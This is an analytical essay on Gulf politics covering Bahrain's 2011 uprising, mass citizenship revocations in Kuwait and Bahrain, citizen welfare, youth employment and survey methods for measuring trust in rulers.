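In early 2009, Justin Gengler, who also worked on the Qatari experiment on benefits, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 435 households in Bahrain to test the link between welfare and loyalty. Warner, who interviewed him for the website Jadaliyya, calls it the first mass political survey of Bahraini citizens.

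Gengler asked people about their economic situation and political views. If benefits increase support for the government, people who are satisfied with their economic situation should support it more than those who are dissatisfied, among both Sunnis and Shia. He reports in MERIP's *Bahrain's Sunni Awakening* (2012) that this was true of Sunnis, but that support among Shia was unrelated to material well-being.

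On this evidence, the payment of 1,000 dinars was more likely to keep Sunnis loyal than to win over Shia. In a later book, *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf*, Gengler argues that the state does not offer every citizen the same bargain and that some would refuse it anyway.

The survey does not show that Shia were indifferent to money. If 60 to 70 per cent of the sample was Shia, Gengler had about 280 Shia respondents, enough to detect a moderate link between their finances and their political views but perhaps not a weak one. A prosperous Shia merchant may also resent the state because it would never let his son become an army officer, which is a complaint about how the state distributes benefits. And if the Middle East Institute's account is right, sect predicted political views so well partly because the government had made it matter, though the result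 still fits poorly with the classic theory.

### Why the security forces held

A small number of police officers joined the protesters in uniform on 22 February, and some marched with them three days later. If many more had joined them, the government might have fallen. But Bahrain's army of about 12,000 people had few Shia members and many foreign recruits. Sunni officers might fear what a Shia-led government would do to them, and the foreigners had even less reason to side with the protesters. The protesters had understood this for years. Shia leaders complained about foreign recruitment in the 1990s, and the young organisers of 2011 wanted the state to revoke citizenship it had granted for political purposes.

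According to the commission, the Saudi-led forces guarded oil fields and other important sites and took no part in riot control. Their arrival freed more Bahraini units for that work and made clear to the protesters that defeating their own government would not be enough.

Bahrain's neighbours also sent money. In March 2011 the richer Gulf monarchies promised it 10 billion dollars over ten years, or about 17,600 dollars for each citizen. In 2018, when Bahrain's debts alarmed lenders, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised another 10 billion. A fiscal crisis would therefore force Bahrain's government to bargain with its citizens only if its neighbours could not or would not rescue it. The 2026 war has made that more likely by straining their budgets as well as Bahrain's.

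The government blamed Iran for much of the unrest. Iran had claimed Bahrain until 1970, and Bahrain's government accused it of backing a failed coup in 1981. In 2011 officials alleged that Hassan Almeshaima, an opposition leader, had stopped in Beirut on his way home from exile to consult Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. They also said the Gulf forces would deter an Iranian intervention.

The commission found that the government's evidence did not establish a discernible link between Iran and specific incidents in February and March 2011. It could not check many of the claims because they rested on secret intelligence, so its finding does not rule out an Iranian role. But the movement's local causes are well documented and are enough to explain it without foreign involvement.

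### Parliament since 2011

Al Wefaq held 18 of the 40 elected seats in parliament, and all 18 of its members resigned during the uprising. The society boycotted the by-elections for those seats and the 2014 general election. A court dissolved it in 2016 and dissolved Wa'ad, a secular opposition society, the following year. A 2018 law barred former members of dissolved societies from standing for parliament. Bahrainis still elect 40 deputies, but neither society can compete for the seats.

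The deputies who remain have little freedom to dissent. In May 2026 the elected chamber expelled three members who had opposed a royal decree on citizenship (Dawn, *Bahrain expels three lawmakers from parliament in row over royal decree*, 2026).

Bahrain was due to hold parliamentary and municipal elections in 2026 (The Daily Tribune, *MPs to Reconvene for Final Session Ahead of Next Year's Elections*, 2025). At the end of April, the king instead extended the sitting parliament's term by a year from 12 December 2026, citing "necessity under the current circumstances" (The Daily Tribune, 2026). Article 58 of the constitution lets him extend a term by up to two years. The government gave municipal councils an extra six months in an edict published by Gulf Daily News (2026).

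Iran had attacked Bahrain that spring, so the government had some reason to worry about holding a campaign. But the elections were still months away, and on the day of the order the king said Bahrain had overcome the Iranian aggression, as Gulf Daily News reported. He could have waited to see whether voting would be safe.

The speaker, Ahmed Al Musallam, said the extension reflected the king's "confidence in the legislative authority" (Gulf Daily News). In September, deputies told Akhbar Al-Khaleej that they would use the extra session to work on living standards, jobs and social protection while keeping the public finances sustainable (*نواب يرسمون ملامح أولويات عمل المجلس خلال دور الانعقاد القادم*, 2026). One committee chairman said that the king's opening speech would guide their work. The deputies have a fifth year in office because the king extended their term, and voters cannot judge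 their work at the polls until late 2027.

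## Who is a citizen, and how can citizenship be taken away?

Gulf citizenship normally passes from father to child, and rulers can grant it or take it away by decree. Since 2024 Kuwait has withdrawn citizenship from more than 70,000 people, or about one citizen in 22. Neither Kuwait nor Bahrain lets a court overturn such a decision.

### Why the list of citizens matters

A government funded by taxes usually gains from having more citizens, because most of them will work and pay taxes. In a rentier state, a new citizen is mainly another person with a claim on the oil money. Suppose a government distributes 30 billion dollars a year among 1.5 million citizens, or 20,000 dollars each. If it takes nationality from a fifth of them, it can give the others 25,000 dollars each or keep the 6 billion dollars it saves.

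Citizens who feel sure of their own status therefore have a reason to want fewer fellow citizens. The ruler can also use the loss of citizenship as a threat. A striker risks his salary, but someone who loses his nationality can lose his salary, pension, passport and right to live in the country all at once. Most of the leverage that Gulf citizens have left is their ability to withhold obedience, and this threat makes doing so more dangerous.

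Kuwaiti nationality brings interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations as well as public jobs, free services and subsidies, according to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025). Many people first learn that the state has withdrawn their citizenship when they see their names in a newspaper list, according to Stockwood's *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (2026). They hand their identity papers to a special committee and sign a "voluntary" waiver of their nationality. In return they get temporary papers as stateless persons, and they have a year to obtain another nationality and apply for residence.

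| What is at stake | What happens without valid Kuwaiti papers |
|---|---|
| Work | State jobs and pensions stop |
| Housing and property | Owners have trouble exercising their property rights, and subsidies end |
| Schooling and health care | Access stops, including support for disabled people |
| Travel | The Kuwaiti passport is no longer valid |
| Money | Banks suspend their services |

The government has made some exceptions, mostly for foreign-born wives of citizens, but it has not published full details. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes a mother who had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives. After losing her nationality, she did not know how she would pay her rent.

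### Descent, grades and the bidoon

Kuwait's 1959 nationality law treats people as Kuwaiti "by origin" if their families settled in the country before 1920 and stayed until the law was introduced. Others could become Kuwaiti only by naturalisation, which required a decree from the emir on the interior minister's recommendation. The child of a Kuwaiti father is Kuwaiti whoever the mother is. The child of a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father normally is not, although the interior minister may treat the child as Kuwaiti until adulthood if the father has died, is in prison or has irrevocably divorced the mother, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights.

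These grades of citizenship carried different political rights from the start, and governments have changed the rules several times:

| Group | Rules of 1962 | After the reforms of 1994 and 2005 | Rules since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who are Kuwaiti by origin | Vote and stand | Vote and stand | Vote and stand, if elections resume |
| Women who are Kuwaiti by origin | Neither | Vote and stand, from 2005 | Vote and stand, if elections resume |
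| Naturalised citizens | Men could vote after 20 years, but not stand | Vote after a waiting period, but not stand | Neither |
| Children of naturalised citizens | Same as their fathers | Same as Kuwaitis by origin | Neither |
| Bidoon | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In 1986, when the first naturalised men were about to get the vote, the emir added ten years to their wait.

The 1959 law favoured people with documents. Families in the town could produce title deeds, birth certificates and travel papers, whereas herding families had moved around and kept few records. Some of those who did not get nationality became bidoon (from the Arabic for "without"), long-term residents whom no state recognises as citizens. Many belong to northern tribes that lived across parts of Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia before the present borders existed. Estimates of their number in Kuwait range from over 90,000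 (Stockwood) to 120,000 (The National).

Kuwait's rulers have also used nationality to gain supporters. In the 1960s and 1970s Sheikh Jaber al-Ali, a prince who hoped to become crown prince, needed votes in the National Assembly. He had large numbers of bedouin registered as Kuwaitis by origin, so that they could vote and stand for election. According to Crystal's figures, cited in New Lines Magazine, bedouin rose from 21 per cent of voters in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975, and from 14 to 23 of the 50 deputies. Sheikh Jaber never became crown prince. Granting citizenship won votes for a time, but the new voters and their children did not stay loyal, and bedouin deputies later formed the largest part of the opposition.

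### Kuwait's withdrawals since 2024

Kuwait's campaign began on 4 March 2024, when the government withdrew the nationality of 11 people, including Hakim al-Mutairi, the exiled leader of an Islamist party. Later that month, the government opened a telephone line for citizens to report suspected forgers and dual nationals. Withdrawals rose sharply that autumn, after the emir suspended the Assembly.

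A committee under Sheikh Fahad Yousef, the interior minister and a member of the ruling family, reviews the files. Its staff check documents and claims of descent, and can use DNA tests and iris scans. It sends its recommendations to the cabinet, which approves them, and the official gazette publishes the decision. The legal grounds are broad:

- **Fraud:** forged documents or false statements.
- **Dual nationality:** holding another nationality without permission, which Kuwait forbids.
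- **State interests:** acts against the "supreme interests" of the state. Since December 2024 these grounds have included criticism of the emir or of religious figures, according to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*.
- **Naturalisation the state no longer accepts:** mainly grants to wives and to people who had rendered services to the country.

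Kuwaiti courts had long treated nationality as a matter for the government. Decree-Law 52 of 2026 made this explicit by classifying decisions on nationality as sovereign acts, which judges cannot review. *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), by the rights group ADHRB, dates the law to 13 April, though the Gulf Centre for Human Rights gives 10 May. People have been able to submit grievances online since May 2025, but the cabinet that approved the withdrawals of citizenship also appointed the committee that hears the grievances.

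Under the same law, a woman who became Kuwaiti by marriage loses her nationality if she is divorced or widowed and has no children, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). ADHRB reports that further amendments in July 2026 closed the path to naturalisation altogether.

On 18 August Kuwait's cabinet approved stripping naturalised citizens of their political rights (Arab Times' *Kuwait Citizenship Law Shake-Up* (2026)), and the change became Decree-Law 79. It bars them from voting, standing for election and being appointed to any legislative body, according to ARY News' *Kuwait amends nationality law* (2026). The ban on appointments would matter if the emir replaced the Assembly with an appointed council like Saudi Arabia's, as some Kuwaitis expect. New Lines Magazine reported in the spring that only Kuwaitis by origin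 could vote and that descendants of naturalised citizens would also count as naturalised, so the August law may partly confirm an earlier change.

### How many people have lost their nationality?

Officials stopped announcing regular totals in September 2025. The best count since then comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that adds up the decrees in the official gazette.

| Date | Total since the campaign began | Where the figure comes from |
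|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | More than 35,000 | The National |
| March 2025 | About 42,000 | The National |
| August 2025 | About 50,000 | The interior minister |
| 15 April 2026 | 71,059 | The Newsroom Initiative |

Kuwait's government paused its announcements of citizenship revocations during the war with Iran and resumed them days after the ceasefire. In June it revoked the citizenship of 2,192 people in seven decrees, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026). Basir's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (2026) puts the number at 2,193. In October six decrees revoked the citizenship of another 415 people, most of whom had gained it through a relative (Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026)). Gulf media reported that they included Mahmoud Haidar, a billionaire investor. On 6 December the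 government revoked the citizenship of 33 more people (Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026)).

These three rounds bring the total to about 73,700, not counting any other rounds since April. The total may be about 2,200 too high, because bne IntelliNews reports 2,182 withdrawals on 14 April and Basir gives the same number for the main group in June. That number may belong to only one of the two rounds.

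The April count is the safest basis for working out what share of citizens have lost their nationality:

71,059 / 1,545,000 citizens = 4.6 per cent

In a country of 50 million citizens, roughly the size of Spain, the same share would be 2.3 million people.

The count leaves out many wives, children and grandchildren who lose their nationality along with the person named in a decree. A Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total, including dependants, could be 250,000 to 300,000, which would be 16 to 19 per cent of Kuwait's citizens.

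This larger estimate is much less certain. The Newsroom Initiative attributes 31,703 withdrawals to women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, and their children normally keep the nationality they got from their fathers. If these women added no dependants to the total, the remaining 39,000 or so people would need to average between 4.5 and 6 dependants each. That many is possible when the state cancels a grandfather's nationality, but it seems high as an average.

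### Fraud, money or exclusion?

The government says it is correcting fraud, and there clearly was some. One man told New Lines Magazine about a stateless shepherd who gave a naturalisation official three sheep. The official took the completed file of someone who could not be found and put the shepherd's photograph on it. Another Kuwaiti had used his dead son's name to register a foreign boy who worked for him. The interior minister has called the withdrawals painful but necessary for "the rule of law". In some rounds the government cited fraud in nearly every case. On 6 March 2025 it accused 451 of at least 464 people of forgery or fraud, according to Middle East Eye.

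Critics reply that most people who lost their nationality had obtained it legally. Women who had married Kuwaitis make up about 45 per cent of the Newsroom Initiative's count. Because Kuwait forbids dual nationality, they had given up their previous nationality to become Kuwaiti, and many are now stateless. Middle East Eye describes a former Saudi, Layla, whom Kuwait told to recover her old nationality. The Saudi authorities refused to help and said Kuwait had to deal with the consequences.

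The state also took nationality from people it had once rewarded for service, including the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya and the actor Dawood Hussein. The interior minister asked what an artist had given the country, and said, "You got paid for the work you did." He was giving an opinion about who deserves to be Kuwaiti, not alleging fraud. Evidence of forgery could justify taking a forger's nationality after a fair hearing, but not cancelling the nationality of tens of thousands of women who followed the rules.

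Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam thinks Kuwait's government is partly trying to protect its welfare system by paying fewer people. bne IntelliNews makes a similar argument and points to the country's deficits. Saving money may be one motive, but the timing and details of the withdrawals only partly support this. The state had withdrawn citizenship from about 50,000 people by August 2025, six months before the war cut off its oil exports. It also offered to restore some benefits to women who had lost them, which reduces the saving.

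The emir and his interior minister have talked more about identity than about money. In March 2025 the emir prayed for help in returning Kuwait to its "native people". When a television host suggested that the campaign to revoke citizenship would shrink the population, the minister replied, "Let the population be whatever it will." A former deputy told New Lines Magazine that the real target was Kuwait's democracy. The bedouin who make up most of the naturalised population had formed the core of the parliamentary opposition, so a smaller electorate would suit a ruler who found the old Assembly too combative.

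Some citizens had wanted this policy for years. A lobby called the Group of 80, made up of journalists, politicians and businesspeople from founding families, campaigned against dual nationals and suspected forgers. After the 2016 election, some deputies proposed giving judges the power to revoke nationality, and the group helped defeat the proposal. The government's campaign since 2024 may therefore be a response to what one group of citizens had asked for, though it harmed another group.

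The withdrawals also put pressure on people who are still Kuwaiti. The minister said that women would get their benefits back only "if their security file is clean". A young man whose family had broken no rules told New Lines Magazine that he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti. Mohammed al-Mail, a critic who has lived in Britain since 2017, lost his nationality after the authorities had sentenced him several times in his absence. *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality* (Stockwood, 2026) reports that the authorities have made a practice of targeting dissidents. Most of those affected were not activists, but the public cannot easily tell who lost nationality for fraud and who lost it for speaking out. That uncertainty helps explain why so few Kuwaitis have objected openly, though some told New Lines Magazine that they had lost faith in the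 opposition's leaders.

### Bahrain

Bahrain has revoked the nationality of far fewer people than Kuwait has, mainly people it accuses of disloyalty. In November 2012, the year after the uprising, it revoked the nationality of 31 people, including former members of parliament. By early 2019 rights groups had counted nearly 1,000 revocations, many of them ordered by courts in mass trials. That April the king restored the nationality of 551 people. This ended hardship, but it also showed that a Bahraini's nationality could depend on the king's decision.

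On 27 April 2026 Bahrain revoked the citizenship of 69 people, whom the interior ministry accused of glorifying or sympathising with Iran's attacks or of dealing with foreign parties. It relied on a clause covering harm to the kingdom's interests and breaches of "the duty of loyalty", according to Dawn's *Bahrain revokes citizenship of 69 people for 'glorifying or sympathising'*. The 69 included relatives of the accused (Semafor's *Bahrain strips citizenship from Iran sympathizers*).

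All 69 Bahrainis stripped of their citizenship were Shia of Iranian descent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). The Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy, which investigated the cases with Human Rights Watch, found that 33 were children, the youngest 19 days old, and that at least 46 people became stateless. The ministry said they were "of non-Bahraini origin", but some had papers showing their families had held Bahraini nationality for generations, in one case for over a century.

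Al-Monitor's *Stateless and forced into exile, Bahraini families stuck in limbo* (2026) describes how Ali, aged 31, saw his name and his three-month-old daughter's in news reports about 69 people whose citizenship Bahrain had withdrawn. Within days he, his wife and the baby had to leave for Iran. Others had nowhere to go. Bahrain sent some people to Turkey, which sent them back. It later sent them to Oman. Up to 14 per cent of Bahrain's population has Iranian ancestry, so the withdrawals were also a warning to a much larger group.

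None of the 69 could appeal. Royal Decree-Law 13 of 2024 had removed nationality cases from the High Civil Court and made them sovereign acts, according to New Lines Magazine's *Three Bahraini Parliamentarians Face Removal After Pushing Back on Citizenship Revocations*. The elected chamber took up the decree again after the April withdrawals and approved it 34 to three (Alhurra's *Bahrain Revokes Citizenship Over “Iran Sympathy”*).

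The king then accused some lawmakers of siding with traitors. He told them to apologise or "to join those they chose to align with", who had left the country or been expelled. On 7 May the chamber voted unanimously to expel Abdulnabi Salman, Mamdouh al-Saleh and Mahdi al-Showaikh, who were absent, Dawn reported. Members said the three men's positions were inconsistent with protecting national security and unity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain Revokes Membership of Three Lawmakers*. The three had objected to the loss of a right to appeal. Someone who wanted the state to punish Iran's supporters could still want a judge to check that it had identified them correctly.

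Bahrain no longer has to publish the names and identity numbers of people who lose their nationality, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). This will make it harder for outsiders to count future withdrawals or find out how many involve children.

### The UAE, Qatar and Oman

From about 2008 the UAE arranged for some of its bidoon to receive passports from the Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa. The passports gave them no right to live in the Comoros, and in the UAE they became foreigners who needed residence permits and could be deported. Ahmed Abdul Khaleq, one of the five activists arrested in April 2011, was a bidoon who had campaigned for other bidoon. The authorities gave him a Comoros passport and in July 2012 put him on a plane to Thailand, though he had never lived in either country.

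Qatar took nationality from thousands of members of the Ghufran, a clan of the Al Murra tribe, mostly in 2004 and 2005. Officials said these people also held Saudi nationality, which Qatari law forbids. Members of the clan saw it as collective punishment for some of their relatives' role in a failed coup in 1996. Many later recovered their nationality, but Human Rights Watch still found stateless families in 2019. Both explanations may be partly true. Families with relatives on both sides of the border often had two sets of papers, but dual nationality was also common among other Gulf tribes, so it does not explain why Qatar singled out this clan.

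In February 2025, Oman issued a new nationality law that allows the state to withdraw nationality from anyone who insults the sultan or the country, or who belongs to a group whose ideas harm Oman's interests. Oman has not withdrawn nationality on Kuwait's scale, but the law's wording is broad enough to cover peaceful criticism. Omanis who join a protest could now lose their nationality as well as their jobs.

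## How well do Gulf citizens live, and does that show influence?

Gulf citizens as a group live long lives, pay little for schools and doctors, and earn far more than most foreign residents. But their children often do badly on international tests, and young people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain can no longer count on the state jobs their parents had. Even where citizens live well, this is evidence of their influence only if rulers would have given them less without it.

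### What the figures measure

Most published figures cover all residents, and citizens are a minority of residents in every Gulf state except Saudi Arabia and Oman. Including foreigners can make citizens look better or worse off than they are.

| Measure | Figures | Who they cover | Likely effect of including foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, 2018 | Qatar 80.1 years, UAE 77.8, Kuwait 75.4 | All residents | Raises the figure somewhat |
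| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Oman 9 | All residents | Small |
| Science score at age 15, 2025 | UAE 458, Qatar 434, Saudi Arabia 413 | All pupils | Raises it, most clearly in the UAE |
| National income per head, 2018 or 2019 | Qatar $61,180, UAE $43,470, Kuwait $33,590 | All residents | Lowers it |

The figures for life expectancy and income come from Kassomeh and Qanas's *Wealth and the Persistence of Authoritarianism in the Gulf States*. The paper describes the life expectancies as citizens', but they appear to be World Bank figures for whole populations, including migrants. Citizens' own life expectancy may be a little lower, because Gulf states screen foreign workers' health, and workers who fall seriously ill often go home, where their deaths do not count in Gulf statistics. Migrants' youth does not automatically raise the figures, because statisticians calculate life expectancy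 from the death rate at each age.

Child mortality is a better guide to citizens' health, because most low-paid migrants leave their children in their home countries. According to Eibl and Hertog, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32.

Kassomeh and Qanas put citizens' income at two or three times the national average. This is possible in Qatar, where citizens are about 12 per cent of residents and would receive 24 to 36 per cent of national income. In Kuwait, where they are 32 per cent, three times the average would give them 96 per cent of national income and leave almost nothing for foreigners, so twice the average is more believable. National income also includes money that households never receive, such as the earnings that sovereign wealth funds reinvest.

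Housing is harder to measure with one number. States give citizens land, cheap loans or finished homes, but families may wait years for any of these. In 2010, tens of thousands of Bahraini families were waiting.

### Test scores

The science scores come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 482 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Pupils typically gain about 20 points in a school year, though the OECD warns against mechanically converting gaps between countries into years of schooling. Singapore's Ministry of Education published reading scores of 433 for the UAE and 418 for Qatar, against an OECD average of 461.

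Foreign pupils account for much of the UAE's lead over its neighbours. Dubai's private schools averaged 522 in science, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Dubai private schools rank among world's top 10 in PISA 2025*. Most Emiratis attend public schools, while most expatriates attend private ones. *The PISA performance gap between national and expatriate students* (Marquez, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) found that Emirati pupils were almost three years of schooling behind expatriates in the 2018 tests. The gap was wider among boys and among better-off pupils.

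If Emiratis made up 40 per cent of the pupils tested in 2025 and scored 60 points less than foreigners on average, the national score of 458 would mean that Emiratis averaged 422 and foreigners 482. Emiratis would then be close to the Saudi score. That score probably describes citizens best because Saudis are a majority of their country's residents.

The OECD (2026) reports that science scores in Qatar and the UAE rose between 2015 and 2025, with more top performers and fewer weak ones. Better teaching could explain this, but so could a larger share of pupils from well-educated foreign families.

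Free education was the benefit Qataris least wanted to lose in the 2016 choice experiment. A government that followed its citizens' wishes closely would presumably try hard to make public schools good as well as free. But weak school results don't prove government neglect, because schools are hard to improve, and pupils who expect a state job whatever their marks have less reason to study.

### Insiders and outsiders

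Averages for citizens also hide large differences among them. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has studied how these differences arise from the way Gulf states share their oil money. The states share it mainly through government jobs rather than conventional welfare payments, according to a summary of his research in REF 2021, a British assessment of universities.

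When revenue falls, a government that distributes money through jobs usually stops hiring, so most of the loss falls on people about to enter the workforce. A government that pays every citizen a cash dividend can spread the loss evenly. If it loses a tenth of its revenue, it can cut everyone's dividend by a tenth.

Young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, the three Gulf states with the least oil income per citizen, have lost the unwritten guarantee of a government job, as Hertog (2023) explains in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE can still afford the guarantee, though he expects them to face similar problems in the long run.

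Hertog calls citizens without access to state jobs "outsiders". They are unemployed or work for private firms, where they compete with migrants. Suppose a shop in Muscat can hire a foreign salesman for 150 rials a month or an Omani for 400. The foreigner may accept 150 because his family lives where food and rent are cheap and the sponsorship system makes it hard for him to look for a better employer. The Omani has to support a family at Omani prices. A quota can force the shop to hire him, but the owner still saves money by employing as few Omanis as the law allows.

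Better-paid private jobs are too scarce to solve this problem. The largest group of jobs in Oman is low-skilled or semi-skilled work in construction and services, according to *Citizenship without Belonging*. Some citizens in private firms are bankers or managers, so not all of them are outsiders.

Unemployed citizens get free public services but no salary, and those in low-paid private jobs miss the public-sector premium. Poorer households in all three countries also pay VAT and are less able to absorb higher energy prices. Citizens who are unemployed or in low-paid private jobs may stay that way for a long time. The Economic Research Forum reports that people in the wider Arab world rarely move from unemployment or informal work into secure jobs.

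*When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) argues that outsiders form a new social class and links their exclusion to unrest in the Gulf since the late 2000s. This challenges the older rentier theory, which held that oil money kept citizens from organising by class. Oman fits Hertog's account best, since unemployed people led protests there in 2011 and 2021. Bahrain fits less well, because its protesters' first demands were constitutional and sect divided the country more sharply than employment did. Kuwait had mass demonstrations in 2011 and 2012 even though it could still offer most citizens a state job.

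Outsiders do seem to have changed labour policy. *The Arab Spring Effect on Labor Politics in Bahrain and Oman* (2015) reports that after 2011 both countries gave private employers less access to cheap foreign workers, partly as a measure against revolution. This hurt business owners, whom Gulf rulers usually protect. Hertog also reports that labour organisations representing outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrants. This makes sense for both groups, because if migrants earned more, employers would have less reason to prefer them to citizens.

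### Are citizens with state jobs happier?

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews research on people who live without ordinary paid work to learn how people might fare if AI did most jobs. It concludes that guaranteed state jobs in the Gulf are compatible with high wellbeing but can leave citizens dependent on the state.

Their evidence on happiness in the Gulf is thin and rests mainly on one 2025 study, which found that public employees in Arab countries reported more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. Most Arabs live outside the Gulf, so the finding may not apply to Gulf citizens. The study also can't show that state jobs made people happier, because people with good connections may be more likely to get those jobs and to be content with life. The figures on how many Gulf citizens held state jobs date from 2001.

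Chan and colleagues acknowledge that high pay and light workloads may explain much of the satisfaction. They have stronger evidence from the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American programme of the 1930s that lengthened participants' lives by about a year. But that programme gave poor young men temporary outdoor work, which has little in common with a career in a Gulf ministry.

The review's main finding is that people cope much better without work if they chose to stop. The review treats youth unemployment in the region as often voluntary, because many young citizens would rather wait for a state job than take a private one. Calling it voluntary is reasonable where the wait usually ends in a job. But an Omani who waits years for a post the state no longer intends to create is closer to the involuntarily unemployed, who tend to suffer lasting harm to their health and life satisfaction.

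### Can surveys show whether citizens trust their rulers?

Nimah Mazaheri, a political scientist at Tufts University, uses surveys of public attitudes to argue that generous governments in Saudi Arabia and the UAE have made citizens wary of change and often sceptical of democracy (*A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns*, Tufts Now, 2023). His argument is plausible, because an Emirati whose grandparents grew up when life expectancy was about 50 has good reasons to be grateful.

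A person who tells a pollster that he distrusts the king gains nothing and may fear that the answer will reach the police. So some people will claim to trust the government when they do not, and others will refuse to take part. This also makes comparisons over time and between groups unreliable. If reported trust rises after a wave of arrests, people may be more satisfied or more frightened. In Bahrain, Shia respondents may hide more distrust than Sunnis do, which would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

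Researchers elsewhere often deal with this problem by using a list experiment. They give a random half of respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government". The difference between the two averages estimates how many people agree with the sensitive statement:

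share who agree = average count with four statements − average count with three

If the two groups' average counts are 2.2 and 1.6, about 60 per cent trust the government. If 85 per cent say they trust it when asked directly, fear or politeness probably adds about 25 percentage points. The method protects individuals but is imprecise. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. Someone who agrees with all four statements also reveals that he trusts the government, and some respondents may not believe that their answers are secret.

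Gengler and colleagues ran choice experiments in Qatar that avoided part of the problem, because respondents did not have to judge the emir. But the results show what Qataris want from the state, not how much they trust it.

### Why rulers might be generous

A ruler may treat citizens well because they have leverage through work, taxes or votes, because he fears a revolt, because custom obliges him, or because generosity to a small population costs him little. The threat of revolt also gives citizens leverage, since they can refuse to obey. But the ruler only needs to calm them, and he may be able to do that without meeting their demands.

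| Reason for generosity | What should happen when revenue falls | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work, taxes or votes | Citizens who have these means of pressure lose less than those who do not | Qataris and Emiratis received benefits like Kuwaitis' without a strong parliament |
| Fear of revolt | Rulers protect the people they fear most and spend more when unrest grows | Oman's new sultan expanded services during a revolt |
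| Custom | Old benefits survive even if nobody would protest | Oman kept its services after the rebels lost |
| Low cost | Benefits shrink along with revenue per citizen | The job guarantee has lasted longest in the three richest states |

Cost clearly affects how generous rulers are. Giving each citizen a benefit worth 10,000 dollars a year would cost Qatar about 4 billion dollars and Saudi Arabia almost 200 billion. But some rulers who can afford to be generous are not, as in Oman before 1970. Some economic models predict that oil-rich rulers will neglect their people, because schools and hospitals bring them little extra income and educated citizens may become opponents.

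The evidence for fear is stronger than for the other motives, largely because of Eibl and Hertog's worldwide comparison, whose main results hold even without the Middle Eastern cases. However, they found the effect for leftist movements, which usually demand redistribution, and not for other movements that aimed to take over the central government, such as religious ones. They had few cases of these other movements, but the limit is important because much of the organised opposition in the Gulf since the 1980s has been Islamist. Repression also rose after threats of every kind, so the same fear can lead to both better clinics and more arrests.

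An earlier study by Mazaheri, which Eibl and Hertog also discuss, found that in developing countries since 1990, oil wealth went with more welfare spending where protests were peaceful and less where they were violent. If fear alone made rulers generous, violent protests should have led to at least as much spending as peaceful ones, though violence can also disrupt public services and give a ruler an excuse for a crackdown.

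Handing out money can also backfire on a frightened ruler who has little of it. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Bahrain's cash payment to families in 2011 did not prevent an uprising.

It is hard to tell whether rulers keep providing benefits out of custom or fear. Leftist movements had almost disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, yet the state went on providing generous services. The sultan may have felt bound by what people had come to expect. He may also have seen that taking benefits away would give opponents a cause to unite around, a risk that Eibl and Hertog point out.

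The loss of the job guarantee helps to distinguish these motives, because it shows that custom alone did not protect a long-established benefit. Governments stopped guaranteeing jobs to young people, while most existing employees, including soldiers and police, kept theirs. Rulers may have thought it more dangerous to anger employees than young people seeking work, but almost any employer short of money would rather stop hiring than dismiss people.

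Kuwait now offers a better test of whether votes protected benefits, because its citizens lost their parliament in 2024 and its government lost most of its oil exports in 2026. If votes did protect benefits, Kuwait should now cut them more than Qatar does for a similar loss of revenue, since Qatar never had such a parliament. Kuwait's 2026/27 budget kept subsidies on basic goods, but one budget is weak evidence, and Kuwait's large savings let it delay harder choices. The comparison also needs to include the more than 70,000 people whose nationality Kuwait has withdrawn. Otherwise, benefits per citizen could hold steady because people who lost their benefits are no longer counted as citizens.

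## What do democracy and accountability indices detect in the Gulf?

Democracy indices registered the crackdown in Bahrain in 2011, Qatar's brief experiment with elections and the closure of Kuwait's parliament in 2024. They are much less reliable for comparing one Gulf state with another. In 2023, for example, one widely quoted index gave Qatar a higher score than Kuwait, although Kuwait's parliament could still force ministers out. None of the indices measures how much influence citizens have over a government that does not need their money.

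### The latest scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates hundreds of features of political systems and combines the ratings into indices. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) contains the scores for the end of 2025. V-Dem's electoral democracy index covers the right to vote, elected office, the quality of elections, and freedom of expression and organisation. Its "liberal component" covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and parliaments place on a government, so it comes closer than the electoral index to measuring horizontal accountability.

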